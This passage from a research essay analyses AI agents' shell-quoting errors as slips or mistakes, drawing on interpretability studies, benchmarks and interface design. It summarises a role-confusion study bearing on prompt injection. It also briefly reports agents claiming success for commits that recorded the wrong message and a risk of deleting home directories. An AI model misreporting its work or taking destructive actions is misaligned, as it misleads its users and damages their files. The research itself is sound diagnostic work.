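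That ordinary model had four layers. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to explain a frontier model this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have a readable meaning, but that the same isn't true of ordinary models. The quote circuit shows that training on code can produce a mechanism for matching quotes, but it is unknown whether a large agent uses anything like it for a Bash string inside a JSON string.

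The best evidence from a production model concerns line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. None of these numbers appears in the tokens. The model managed this for every width tested from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. The researchers could also change where it broke a line by altering its internal character count.

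The researchers also found a way to mislead the model. Some of the attention heads that count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In a Git diff, which lists changes to files, they instead attend to `@@`, the symbol that marks the start of a changed section. When the researchers put `@@` into an ordinary sentence about chemical elements, the heads attended to it there too, and the model stopped predicting a line break that it had previously given a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction came mostly from code.

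Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may be applying a learned expectation in the wrong place. If so, this is a well-documented case of a symbol keeping its technical meaning in prose, although the only consequence was a misplaced line break and the model is now old.

### Style as a clue to who is speaking

The markers in a chat template also tag each stretch of text with a role, such as user message or tool output. In principle, a model could use these tags to tell which mode it is in. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much models rely on them.

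Researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To train the probes, they took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn: system instructions, user message, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. Because the passage stayed the same across all five tags, a probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe rated the model's reasoning 85% likely to be reasoning, on average. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as a user message. In a larger test with four models and 200 real conversations, the researchers tagged users' text as tool output. The probes still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text and less than 20% likely to be tool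 output.

The tags had some effect on the probe's readings, but style had far more. Text further from the start also registered less strongly as system instructions, and adding system tags didn't change this. Plain statements about who had written a passage shifted the readings too.

The probe readings predicted how the models went on to behave, which is a reason to take them seriously. One could still object that a probe's reading is not the same as what the model "believes". Reasoning in ordinary training data has both a reasoning tag and a reasoning style, so training gives a model little reason to represent the two separately.

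For mode errors, the larger problem is that the five roles do not include tool calls. Ye and colleagues measured whether models distinguish a user's words from a tool's output, but not whether models distinguish writing a reply to a person from writing a command for Bash. If style matters as much for the second distinction, commit messages should be especially hard, because they read like prose throughout and only a few characters before them show that a shell will process them.

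### When two formats conflict

A model may also receive conflicting instructions about format. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, including JSON against markdown and JSON against plain English. One instruction in each pair went into the system prompt, where developers set the rules, and the other went into the user's message.

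When there was only one instruction, all eight models followed it more than 94% of the time on average. When two instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest share, but a probe of its activity just before it began to write predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow. A classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompts worded them reached 80%.

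The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Across four conflicts, this raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, the model now wrote plain English 85% of the time, but when the requests were reversed, it still almost never wrote JSON.

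The checker accepted a response as JSON only if all of it was valid, so a single stray sentence counted as a failure. This could make it seem harder to steer the model toward JSON than toward prose, even if prose is not its default. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try to steer the conflict between JSON and markdown.

Their probe predicts which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. They ran each conflict both ways round, so the winning instruction could call for either format, and the probe therefore does not detect a "JSON mode". Most of the errors users report, such as markdown in a shell string, involve no such conflict, because nobody asked for the wrong format.

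### The habit hypothesis

One explanation for markdown in text meant for a shell is habit. Models have read a vast number of English sentences that put function and file names in backticks. When the signs that a shell will process the text are weak, a model could fall back on this pattern, much as Norman's driver followed the more familiar route home without stopping to buy the fish.

The most direct evidence comes from code fences. As with Atlassian's review tool, an outer fence has to be longer than any fence inside it. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) told nine models how many backticks the inner fence would have and asked them to wrap the whole document in another fence. Eight models almost never made the outer fence long enough, and five of these used three backticks nearly every time. The ninth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose a long enough one in 42% of cases when the inner fence had five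 backticks, but in only 13% when it had three.

Three backticks are right for most documents, and a longer fence starts the same way, so this mistake has the structure of a capture error. But some of the models may not have known or recalled the rule. In another test, stating the rule lowered the average failure rate by 23 percentage points. Telling the models to use at least four backticks lowered it from 96% to 65%. That still leaves many failures, but four backticks are not always enough. All nine models are now old, and the researchers turned off reasoning in those that offered it.

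Lee and Kang also found that the symbol matters. Every model produced valid JSON however deeply its curly brackets were nested. The models had more trouble with Python text in triple quotation marks that itself had to contain triple quotation marks. An opening curly bracket looks different from a closing one, whereas a backtick or quotation mark looks the same in both roles, so the model has to know its current state to interpret it. (The JSON test didn't cover quotation marks inside JSON strings, which would have been a fairer comparison with Bash.)

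A model may act out of habit even when it has the right information. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to seven billion parameters on closing one to four round brackets in a line of code. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right answer almost every time, while the complete model averaged 96%. The head's score is slightly inflated because the researchers scored it only on choosing among the four possible answers. Still, many less reliable parts of the model promoted wrong answers and sometimes outweighed it. When the researchers amplified the most reliable parts, accuracy in some models rose from zero to about 100%. This resembles Norman's account, in which several schemas are active at once and the wrong one can determine the action.

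Other findings limit the hypothesis. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays on everyday topics. Ten of them used headings, lists or bold text without being asked. When Freeburg told them to write plain paragraphs, all but one dropped this formatting completely, and that one kept only a little. An explicit instruction can therefore overcome the habit, at least for these features. Freeburg did not count backticks, and essays on everyday topics would contain few.

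Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain how often a model uses markdown either. Freeburg compared ten essays from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten from the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, and found 28 markdown features in the first set and five in the second. Later training can evidently weaken such a habit, and it may strengthen it in other models.

The "nul" files are harder to explain as simple habit, because `/dev/null` is far more common in Bash. If Strahl's readers were right, the model followed a misleading cue from the operating system instead of the more common pattern.

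A frequent default is not always an error. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models free to choose a language wrote Python for at least 93.5% of the tasks in all but one benchmark. Python is a reasonable choice when nothing in the context calls for another language, so choosing it then is not a capture error.

### What would test it

Researchers could test the habit hypothesis with ordinary commands. If it is right, errors should become more common as the text between the opening quote and the risky word gets longer and reads more like prose. Most of the errors should be slips into markdown. Names that people usually put in backticks, such as function names, should cause more errors than equally technical names that people usually leave plain. If the errors depend only on how many parsers the text passes through, the cause is more likely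 to be the difficulty of escaping.

A stronger test would examine the model's internal activity. Researchers could use Ye and colleagues' method to train a probe on identical text, placed inside double quotes in one version and single quotes in the other, then read the probe just before the model writes a backtick that Bash will treat as the start of a command. If the activity indicates single quotes, the model has misclassified the context, which is Norman's mode error. If it correctly indicates double quotes and the model still writes the backtick, something else has overridden that information, as in a capture error. Changing the activity that the probe reads would show whether the model uses it.

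No one seems to have published such a test for shell commands, on either a small model or a large agent. Comparing models that differ only in how much markdown they saw in training would also be useful, but Freeburg notes that no suitable training collections are currently available.

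## Are these errors slips or mistakes?

Until someone runs such a test on a model's internal activity, the evidence has to come from what models write. As with the programmer's commit message, a single command does not show whether its writer knew the rule.

Spreadsheet researchers have the same difficulty with human errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that errors of planning and memory leave few traces in the finished file, and that even slips may leave none. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), researchers would first have to check whether they can apply the categories reliably to finished spreadsheets.

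Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can repeat a prompt with only one thing changed and the model will not remember the first attempt.

### Does a model have an intention to depart from?

A slip is an error in carrying out a sound intention. One could object that a language model has no intentions, only text it is more or less likely to produce, so none of its errors can be slips.

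One reply is to define slips without intentions. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020), which deals with people who label data, defines mistakes as errors caused by lacking a correct mental representation of a concept, and slips as errors people make despite having one. Applying this definition to a model requires only some way to show that the model has the right information. Norman also treats an intention as a parent schema, which, unlike an intention in the everyday sense, does not require wanting anything.

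Another reply is to use the model's own words as the standard. Suppose an agent writes that it will record the commit message exactly as worded, then issues a command that replaces part of the message with the date. The command departs from the stated plan, whatever the model intended, if anything. The model's answers to direct questions can also serve as the standard.

The weakness of this reply is that a stated plan may not produce the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, its reasoning also stated a choice, and in almost all of them the preferred move had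 settled before that statement, typically by more than 500 tokens. The statement may therefore only report a choice that the model had already made.

However, when the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does, even if the model announces its final choice late.

The reply seems good enough for diagnosis if the agent writes its plan before the command, since a later explanation may be made to fit. The plan also has to be at the right level of detail. A badly quoted commit command breaks the plan "record this message exactly" but follows the plan "run `git commit` with this message in double quotes". In Norman's account, the same problem limits people's ability to monitor themselves.

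The objection is right that none of this shows that a model means anything by its plan. But we distinguish slips from mistakes to choose a remedy, and for that we only need to know whether the model had the information it needed and failed to use it.

### Five tests

| Test | Result that suggests a slip | Result that suggests a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the rule | It states the rule correctly | It gets the rule wrong |
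| Repeat the same prompt | It sometimes succeeds | It always fails |
| Allow more reasoning, with no new information | Errors become rarer | Errors stay as common |
| Add advice that states the rule | Little changes | Errors become rarer |
| Ask the model to check its command | It finds the error | It defends the command |

Asking a model "Does Bash run backticks inside double quotes?" hints at the answer. A better test is to show the model a command and ask exactly what Git will record. Even then, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model will write bad commands, because it may have learned a safe pattern without being able to explain it.

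More reasoning can help a model work out a rule that it did not have ready. In the earlier `$5` example, a model could trace the string through both shells character by character and find that the string needs a backslash. Its hasty first attempt would then be closer to what Reason called a knowledge-based mistake, although the model had everything it needed to find the answer.

If a model improves when told to escape dollar signs, the advice may have supplied a missing rule, or it may have prompted the model to apply a rule it had already learned. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test an equally long warning that doesn't state the rule, such as a general request to be careful with punctuation. If that works just as well, the model had probably already learned the rule.

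The question in the last test has to be neutral. One of Norman's speakers said "badminton" when he meant table tennis. When the listener said "What?", he repeated the wrong word, and he noticed it only when the listener repeated it back to him as a question. Asking "Is there a mistake in this command?" gives a stronger hint than repeating the word did. Showing the model the result is an even stronger hint, because an agent that sees a date in the project history can tell that something went wrong even if it hadn't known why it would.

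### Knowing the facts and acting on them

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, ran something like the first test on a large scale, though not with shell commands. They gave 18 systems 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, web navigation and other tasks. Seventeen of the systems pick from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning; the other, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, does reason. Each system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

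Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share.

GPT-6.1 chose the wrong action 10.5% of the time when it had all the facts right and 29.9% of the time when it had at least one wrong, so knowing the facts clearly helped but was not always enough. Most of its errors occurred when it had all the facts right, but this doesn't show that most errors are failures to act on knowledge. GPT-6.1 had all the facts right in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would occur in those situations even if the facts made no difference.

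The questions may also have left out something the decision required. Li, Krishnan and Padman offer a check for this. If no single action is right in all the situations that share the same correct answers, those answers can't determine what to do, and a wrong action may be due to a missing fact.

They then generated situations that pass the check. Some models could answer every question about these situations and choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 points when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the models' own answers chose the right action at least 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the models failed to use information they could extract. In the ordinary situations, though, supplying the correct answers added at most 7 points for all but two systems, so the difficulty there usually had another cause.

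A shell version would need at least two questions: which quotation mark opened the string, and what Bash does with a backtick inside that string. Answering only the first correctly would not show that the model knew enough.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) compares knowledge and action more directly, because both appear in the same reply. The model had to calculate a score for each option and pick the option with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but it did not reliably choose that option. Okcu and colleagues describe three similar cases in which gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked.

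Reasoning often narrows this gap. For tasks that always require an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models recognised the need for the tool but did not call it with how often they called it without recognising the need. In one large Qwen3 model, the first mismatch was 42.58 points more common than the second. In the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points. The two versions were trained differently, so this isn't purely an effect of reasoning. A difference near zero could also mean either that both mismatches were rare or that they were equally common.

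In the grid world, reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best ones given its estimated beliefs and preferences, even though probes recovered its location less accurately afterward. The improvement therefore did not seem to come from a better understanding of the situation. But the researchers inferred the preferences from the model's past moves, and those estimates correctly predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

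### Inconsistent errors are not always slips

The second test is appealing because it is easy to run. If a model quotes a message correctly in seven runs out of ten, it seems natural to conclude that it can do so and that the three failures were slips.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of inconsistency, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. They split a model's error into two parts:

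Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average in the example is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the total error is 0.30, and the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. This always equals the success rate for a single task that a model either passes or fails, so for one quoting task the measure gives no information beyond the number of passes.

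Separating error into bias and variance is more informative for tasks with several possible wrong answers or for comparisons across many tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error from variance for all but Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance, as expected, but left the bias unchanged.

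Variance describes how errors are distributed over repeated runs, while the difference between a slip and a mistake concerns their cause. The two can come apart in both directions:

- **A slip can be consistent.** If Norman's reminder to turn off for the fish store is too weak every evening, he will come home without fish every evening. In the same way, a strong markdown habit could make a model use backticks on every run, even though it can state the rule against them.
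- **A mistake can be inconsistent.** A model that has no idea which quotation marks are safe may use single quotes half the time and be right by luck.

Li, Krishnan and Padman found errors that look like the first kind. All 14 of the fast systems with reasonable accuracy chose wrongly in the same 141 situations despite answering every factual question correctly. If the errors had been independent, the researchers would have expected no such situations. At least six of the systems use the same Qwen model or a version of it, so they were not really independent. Some of the situations may also have required a fact that nobody asked about. Still, random variation is a poor explanation for errors that so many systems share.

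Test settings can also hide variance. QuoteBench ran the Qwen and Gemini models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely token each time. A model that fails every time at temperature 0 might often succeed at a higher temperature.

### Errors with the plan supplied

The clearest evidence that models make slips comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Models received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model was given both the knowledge it needed, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the named words, so it only had to carry out the plan.

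Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, it can expect to complete this many steps with probability *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Its odds would fall below even by step 15 only if its accuracy per step were about 95.5% or less, which is lower than these models' accuracy at the start.

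Accuracy declined over the conversation. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. With no errors in the history, the largest models they tested this way were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. A new total counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so carrying an old error forward did not in itself lower the score.

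Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Asking models without reasoning to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

These errors are slips or lapses by Reason's definition, because the plan was sound and the model had just shown it could do the step. They are not mode errors, because the meaning of the input did not change. The task is artificial, although the researchers found the same effect of earlier errors in more realistic agent benchmarks. If this effect extends to shell commands, an agent with several badly quoted commands in its session would be more likely to write another, but no one seems to have tested this.

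### The tests applied to QuoteBench

In QuoteBench's disclosed condition, the prompt accurately describes the extra shell. QuoteBench varied the models' reasoning effort and, in a separate test, added advice on escaping. The table shows the percentage of the 56 tasks passed at each effort setting, from lowest to highest, and the change in percentage points when advice was added. One task is worth 1.8 points.

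| Model | Tasks passed as effort rises (%) | Change with advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.1, 92.9, 98.2, 98.2 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6, 92.9, 91.1, 100 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7, 91.1, 96.4, 100, 98.2 | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3, 48.2, 50.0, 62.5, 94.6 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2, 28.6, 64.3, 62.5 | +25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1, 37.5, 32.1, 26.8 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6, 28.6 | +1.8 |
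| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | +1.8 |

Opus 4.8's errors are the most likely to be slips. It passed 22 tasks at the lowest effort and 53 at the highest, with no new information in the prompt. General improvement explains little of this, because its score without the extra shell rose by only six tasks. When the researchers ran its disclosed replies directly, the number that worked fell from 39 to 25 as effort rose, so the model was probably adding more escapes for the outer shell. Advice raised its score by only four tasks. It evidently had usable knowledge that it often failed to apply at low effort, though it may have worked out some of the escaping instead of remembering it.

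**Sonnet 4.6** is harder to classify. Advice raised its score from 32 tasks to 46, which suggests that it lacked a rule. But it could also work out a good deal by itself, since without advice its score rose from 13 tasks at the lowest effort, where it wrote almost nothing except the command, to 36 at the second-highest. The score with advice is well above any it reached without it, so the advice probably supplied or brought to mind something that its reasoning tended to miss.

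Haiku 4.5 may be a better example of a missing rule. It wrote thousands of tokens per task at every effort setting and still failed most of the tasks, but it passed seven more when given advice. However, the effort setting barely changed how much it wrote, so its flat scores are weak evidence about whether even more reasoning would help.

Reasoning did not improve Qwen3.5-27B's results, although it raised the model's average output from 20 tokens to 7,489. Advice helped it solve only one more task. This rules out a simple slip that more thought would fix. The model may be unable to apply the rule even when told it, or it may ignore the description of the extra shell, as its results with different quotation marks suggested. Asking it what Bash does with `"$5"` would help distinguish these explanations, but QuoteBench did not include such questions.

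**Flash-Lite** gave identical replies at all four effort settings, so the reasoning test never really took place.

Advice made little difference for the three strongest models, and GPT-5.6-sol's score fell. The advice may have repeated what these models had already learned. Changes this small could also be due to chance, given how much Opus 4.8's compensation varied between repeated runs. The effort scores are similarly uncertain because each comes from a single reply per task, and Li and colleagues do not claim that these scores measure the causal effect of effort.

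None of this applies when the prompt hides the extra shell. A model that then writes a correct command for direct execution was misinformed. It neither departed from its plan nor planned badly on the information it had. More thought helps only if the prompt contains the fact the model needs to think about, and the scores fit this explanation. As effort rose, the original commands did hardly any better when run through the hidden shell. No model's score changed by more than 5.4 points, and the number of Opus 4.8's commands that worked went from 16 to 17.

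### Emoticons and misread requests

In the emoticon study, step-by-step prompting barely changed the average confusion rate. This would make sense if the models had misunderstood the request from the start. A model that takes `~` to be the folder the user wants deleted can reason carefully about how to delete a home directory and write a command that works correctly but deletes the wrong target.

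The two traditions in error research would classify this case differently. Norman would call it a mode error, which is a kind of slip, because the model has put a symbol from a conversation into the wrong category. Reason would call it a mistake, because the action faithfully carries out a wrong plan. The remedy is the same in either case, since the model has to reconsider what the user meant, and more care with Bash syntax would not help.

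The evidence for misinterpretation is suggestive at best, because the requests were vague and the prompt discouraged written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues list a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, which would have been a version of the fifth test, but they report no results for it. The only hint comes from the agent that defended its wildcard as part of the request.

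A better experiment would be to give the same requests to a model that reasons before it answers, and compare its reasoning with its command. If the model identifies the home directory as the target in its reasoning, it has misread the request. If it identifies the `tmp` folder but still writes a tilde in the command, the error is a slip.

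## Interface remedies: removing, marking and checking modes

A well-designed interface can prevent a quoting error without anyone having to determine whether it would have been a slip or a mistake. If an agent passes Git a commit message in a file, any backticks in it stay intact, whether the model never learned Bash's quoting rule or learned it but would have failed to apply it.

Norman turned his work on slips into advice for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). For mode errors, it comes down to three rules:

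- avoid modes where possible;
- mark the remaining modes clearly;
- make commands differ between modes, so that a command given in the wrong mode does little harm.

O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a list from a design textbook, includes some of Norman's other conclusions. Designers should avoid overlapping command sequences because they can lead to capture errors, and should make systems insensitive to errors because people will make them under any design.

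A backtick in a double-quoted commit message has almost none of these safeguards. It is valid in both markdown and Bash, the only sign of the mode is a quotation mark that may be far away, and Bash runs the enclosed command immediately.

### Sounds, a pink screen and a foot pedal

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) cites only one earlier experiment that dealt directly with marking modes. In 1986, Andrew Monk had a computer respond to each keystroke with a sound that depended on the mode, which reduced mode errors by a third. He chose sound because people don't always look at the screen. But the sound came only after the user pressed a key, so it could not prevent the first wrong keystroke.

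Sellen and her colleagues wanted feedback that people could use before they acted. They recruited 12 expert users of vi and 12 people who had never used it, and gave them a cut-down version of the editor. Participants had to insert the string "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalised words. Every three to six seconds, another computer beeped until they clicked on a number. These interruptions made it easy to forget which mode the editor was in.

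Each participant worked under four conditions. They switched modes either with the usual keys or by holding down a piano pedal while inserting text, and the screen either turned dark pink in insert mode or stayed white. Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal explained 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors and the screen only 4.1% to 4.8%. (The ranges depend on whether an unnecessary press of Escape counts as an error.) The pedal also shortened the time people needed to resume editing after an interruption, but the pink screen did not.

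In a second experiment, 15 experts used the keyboard, the same held pedal, and a latching pedal that they pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. When the researchers left out the extra Escapes, the held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either of the others, while the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. This suggests that the benefit did not come simply from using a foot. Sellen and colleagues concluded that feedback works best when users actively maintain the mode.

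The evidence for this is good, though it comes from one simple editing task that lasted about an hour. People might get used to the pedal over weeks of work. Five of the 11 experts who ranked the conditions in the first experiment still preferred the keyboard.

### What would a pedal be for a model?

A model can't use a foot pedal, but some of these designs have rough counterparts in text. The pink screen resembles a tool description in the prompt. Both are present before the user or model acts, and both are easy to ignore. QuoteBench tested this kind of marking on models with a sentence disclosing the extra shell, which helped six of the eight models.

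Monk's sounds are harder to reproduce. A harness normally responds only after the model has finished a command, so its feedback comes much later than a sound after one keystroke. It could still make that feedback more informative by returning the exact arguments the program received. In the Windows test with 13 models, the agent reported success in half of the runs that recorded a wrong commit message, so its feedback was evidently not enough. A closer counterpart to Monk's sounds would interrupt the model as it writes and insert a note such as "inside double quotes, Bash will expand this", but nobody seems to have published a test of that.

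A quoted heredoc works like the latching pedal, because the model marks the mode only at the start and the end. A format that worked like the held pedal would make the model mark every line. OpenAI's patch format for coding agents does this for new files, where each line has to start with a plus sign. Researchers could compare how many errors models make in long heredocs and in a format of this kind, but no such comparison seems to exist.

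The plus signs might not help, because a model could produce them as automatically as any other text. The held pedal involved muscular tension, which is difficult to ignore. But a mark on every line is always close to the text it applies to. In the research on role confusion, text further from the start of a conversation registered less strongly as system instructions, so distance may matter for these marks too.

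Another remedy is to use an action that is safe in every mode, as the experts did with their extra Escapes. In vi, pressing Escape in navigation mode does nothing except perhaps cause a beep, so experienced users press it whenever they are unsure. The habit would not have worked with the latching pedal, because an extra press changed the mode. An extra backslash in a command is similarly unsafe, because it protects a backtick in double quotes but ends up in the text inside a quoted heredoc. Writing the message to a file is closer to pressing Escape, because it is safe even if the model would have quoted the text incorrectly in Bash.

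### Making the symbols differ

Norman's third rule suggests a simple change to how harnesses handle backticks. Bash has two notations for command substitution, `$( )` and the older backticks. A harness could reject any command in which Bash would act on a backtick, and return an instruction to use `$( )` for command substitution. The backtick would then have only its markdown meaning in anything the model writes, and `` git commit -m "Fix `date` handling" `` would produce an error instead of a commit with the wrong message.

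This would restrict models little, because they can write every legitimate substitution in the other notation. A similar rule could reject `$5` and `$HOME`, because Bash also accepts `${5}` and `${HOME}`. A price in double quotes would then cause an error instead of disappearing. But the short forms are common in legitimate commands, so the harness would reject many more valid commands. Neither rule would help if the model responded to the error by mechanically switching notation, so the error message would also have to explain how to keep the text literal. As with the line marks, there do not seem to be any published results on either rule.

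### Keeping literal text away from the shell

Avoiding the mode altogether is more reliable. The harness can accept the commit message in several ways that keep Bash from reading it:

| How the agent supplies the message | What parses the text before Git gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a Bash command | JSON parser, then Bash | Bash may expand backticks and dollar signs |
| As one item in a list of arguments | JSON parser | No pipes or redirection |
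| In the "message" field of a special commit tool | JSON parser | Developers need a tool for each operation |
| In a file written with an editing tool | JSON parser | An extra step and a file to delete |
| In a file written with a plain-text tool | Nothing | An extra step and a file to delete |

A plain-text tool takes the model's text without JSON around it. OpenAI introduced such tools with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model doesn't have to escape quotation marks and line breaks for JSON, but if the tool is a shell, Bash still parses all of the text.

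Passing arguments as a list bypasses the shell, but the program that receives them still interprets them by its own rules. If a file is called `-rf`, the list `["rm", "-rf"]` does not delete it, because `rm` treats the name as options. On Windows, the operating system passes a new program a single string, so the arguments have to be joined first and the program has to split them again. The lost quotation marks in Windows PowerShell 5.1 come from this step.

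When a harness needs to put the model's command inside another one, it can escape the command first. Take the earlier example, in which the model wants to write `$5` to a file:

```
printf '%s\n' '$5' > out.txt
```

A standard quoting function puts single quotes around the whole command and replaces each single quote inside it with `'\''`:

```
bash -c 'printf '\''%s\n'\'' '\''$5'\'' > out.txt'
```

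This is hard to read, but no person or model has to write it. The outer Bash removes exactly what the function added, so the inner Bash gets the original command.

Li and colleagues replayed all 448 stored replies this way, and each had the same outcome as when it ran directly. They got the same result by running each reply from a temporary script. Both methods fixed all 292 commands that had failed only because of the extra shell, while the 33 commands that were wrong to begin with stayed wrong. On a separate set of unpublished tasks, temporary scripts matched the direct result in all 126 cases.

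We would expect perfect scores here, since both methods undo the damage. The researchers call the fixes trivial. The practical difficulty is that a developer has to know that the extra shell exists and be able to change the code that adds it.

A developer who adds escaping should also remove any mention of the extra shell from the prompt. Otherwise, capable models will keep adding backslashes for a shell that no longer affects their text, as happened in QuoteBench when commands written for the extra shell ran directly.

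The harness can't fix quoting by escaping text when the model writes the outer command itself, as in `ssh server "..."`. A developer could instead provide a remote-command tool with one field for the server and another for the script. The harness would then send the script to the remote shell's standard input, so the local shell would never parse it.

### Typed operations and constrained formats

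A further step is to replace shell commands with structured operations, such as "write file" with fields for the path and the content. Li and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with two models and 18 unpublished tasks that suited such operations. The models passed 25 of 36 attempts with structured operations, compared with 35 of 36 with ordinary Bash commands and 35 of 36 with temporary scripts.

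Ten of the 11 failures ended in the wrong final state and one failed during execution. Most often, the model had copied into the content the double angle brackets that QuoteBench's instructions use to show where literal text begins and ends. The Qwen model that copied a code fence from dotCMS's prompt made the same kind of error.

This result shows that removing the shell does not prevent all confusion about literal text, but it is weak evidence against typed operations. The pilot covered only two models and 18 tasks, and an instruction without brackets might have prevented most of the failures. The prompt for typed operations also included an instruction to preserve every literal character, which may have encouraged the models to keep the brackets, though the pilot did not test this.

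Constrained output formats solve the narrower problem of malformed tool calls. As the model writes, the software rules out any next token that would break a given format, so the result is always, for example, valid JSON with the required fields. But a "command" field can still contain any string, including one that Bash will not interpret as intended.

In QuoteBench's tool-call runs, between 98.2% and 100% of replies, depending on the model, already contained a valid call. In one set of 4,368 tool-call runs, 222 failed. Only 20 of those had an invalid call, so a perfect format constraint could have prevented at most 9% of the failures. Another 22 were syntax or usage errors, some of which a constraint based on Bash's grammar might have prevented. The other 180 commands had neither problem but still did the wrong thing or stopped with some other error. A grammar constraint would allow the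 commit message with `date` in backticks, for example, because it is valid Bash.

### Tool descriptions as mode indicators

When an agent needs a real shell, the designer can only mark the mode, partly through field names. The report on over-quoting in Codex pointed out that a field called "cmd" could take either a line for Bash or a list of arguments. The names "bash_script" and "argument_list" would be less ambiguous. This advice is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have measured how much names alone affect quoting errors.

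An indicator also has to show the state that operators need to know. The University of Alberta course slides *Human Error* give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve was stuck open, but its indicator light was off, so the operators thought the valve was closed. The light showed only whether the valve had power.

A tool description has the same weakness if a developer writes it once and the software behind it later changes. It reflects what the developer believed about the path when writing it, just as the light showed power and not the valve's position. The harness could instead generate the description from its current settings, including the name and version of the shell. This would be especially useful on Windows, where the same agent may get Bash on one machine and PowerShell on another. Even then, the description may omit a wrapper that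 another program adds later.

### What a syntax checker catches

A harness can check commands for errors before running them, for example with ShellCheck. In QuoteBench, ShellCheck flagged 34.6% of the 292 commands that failed only because of the extra shell, but also 11.4% of the 123 that still worked with it, so a warning is some evidence that the extra shell will break a command.

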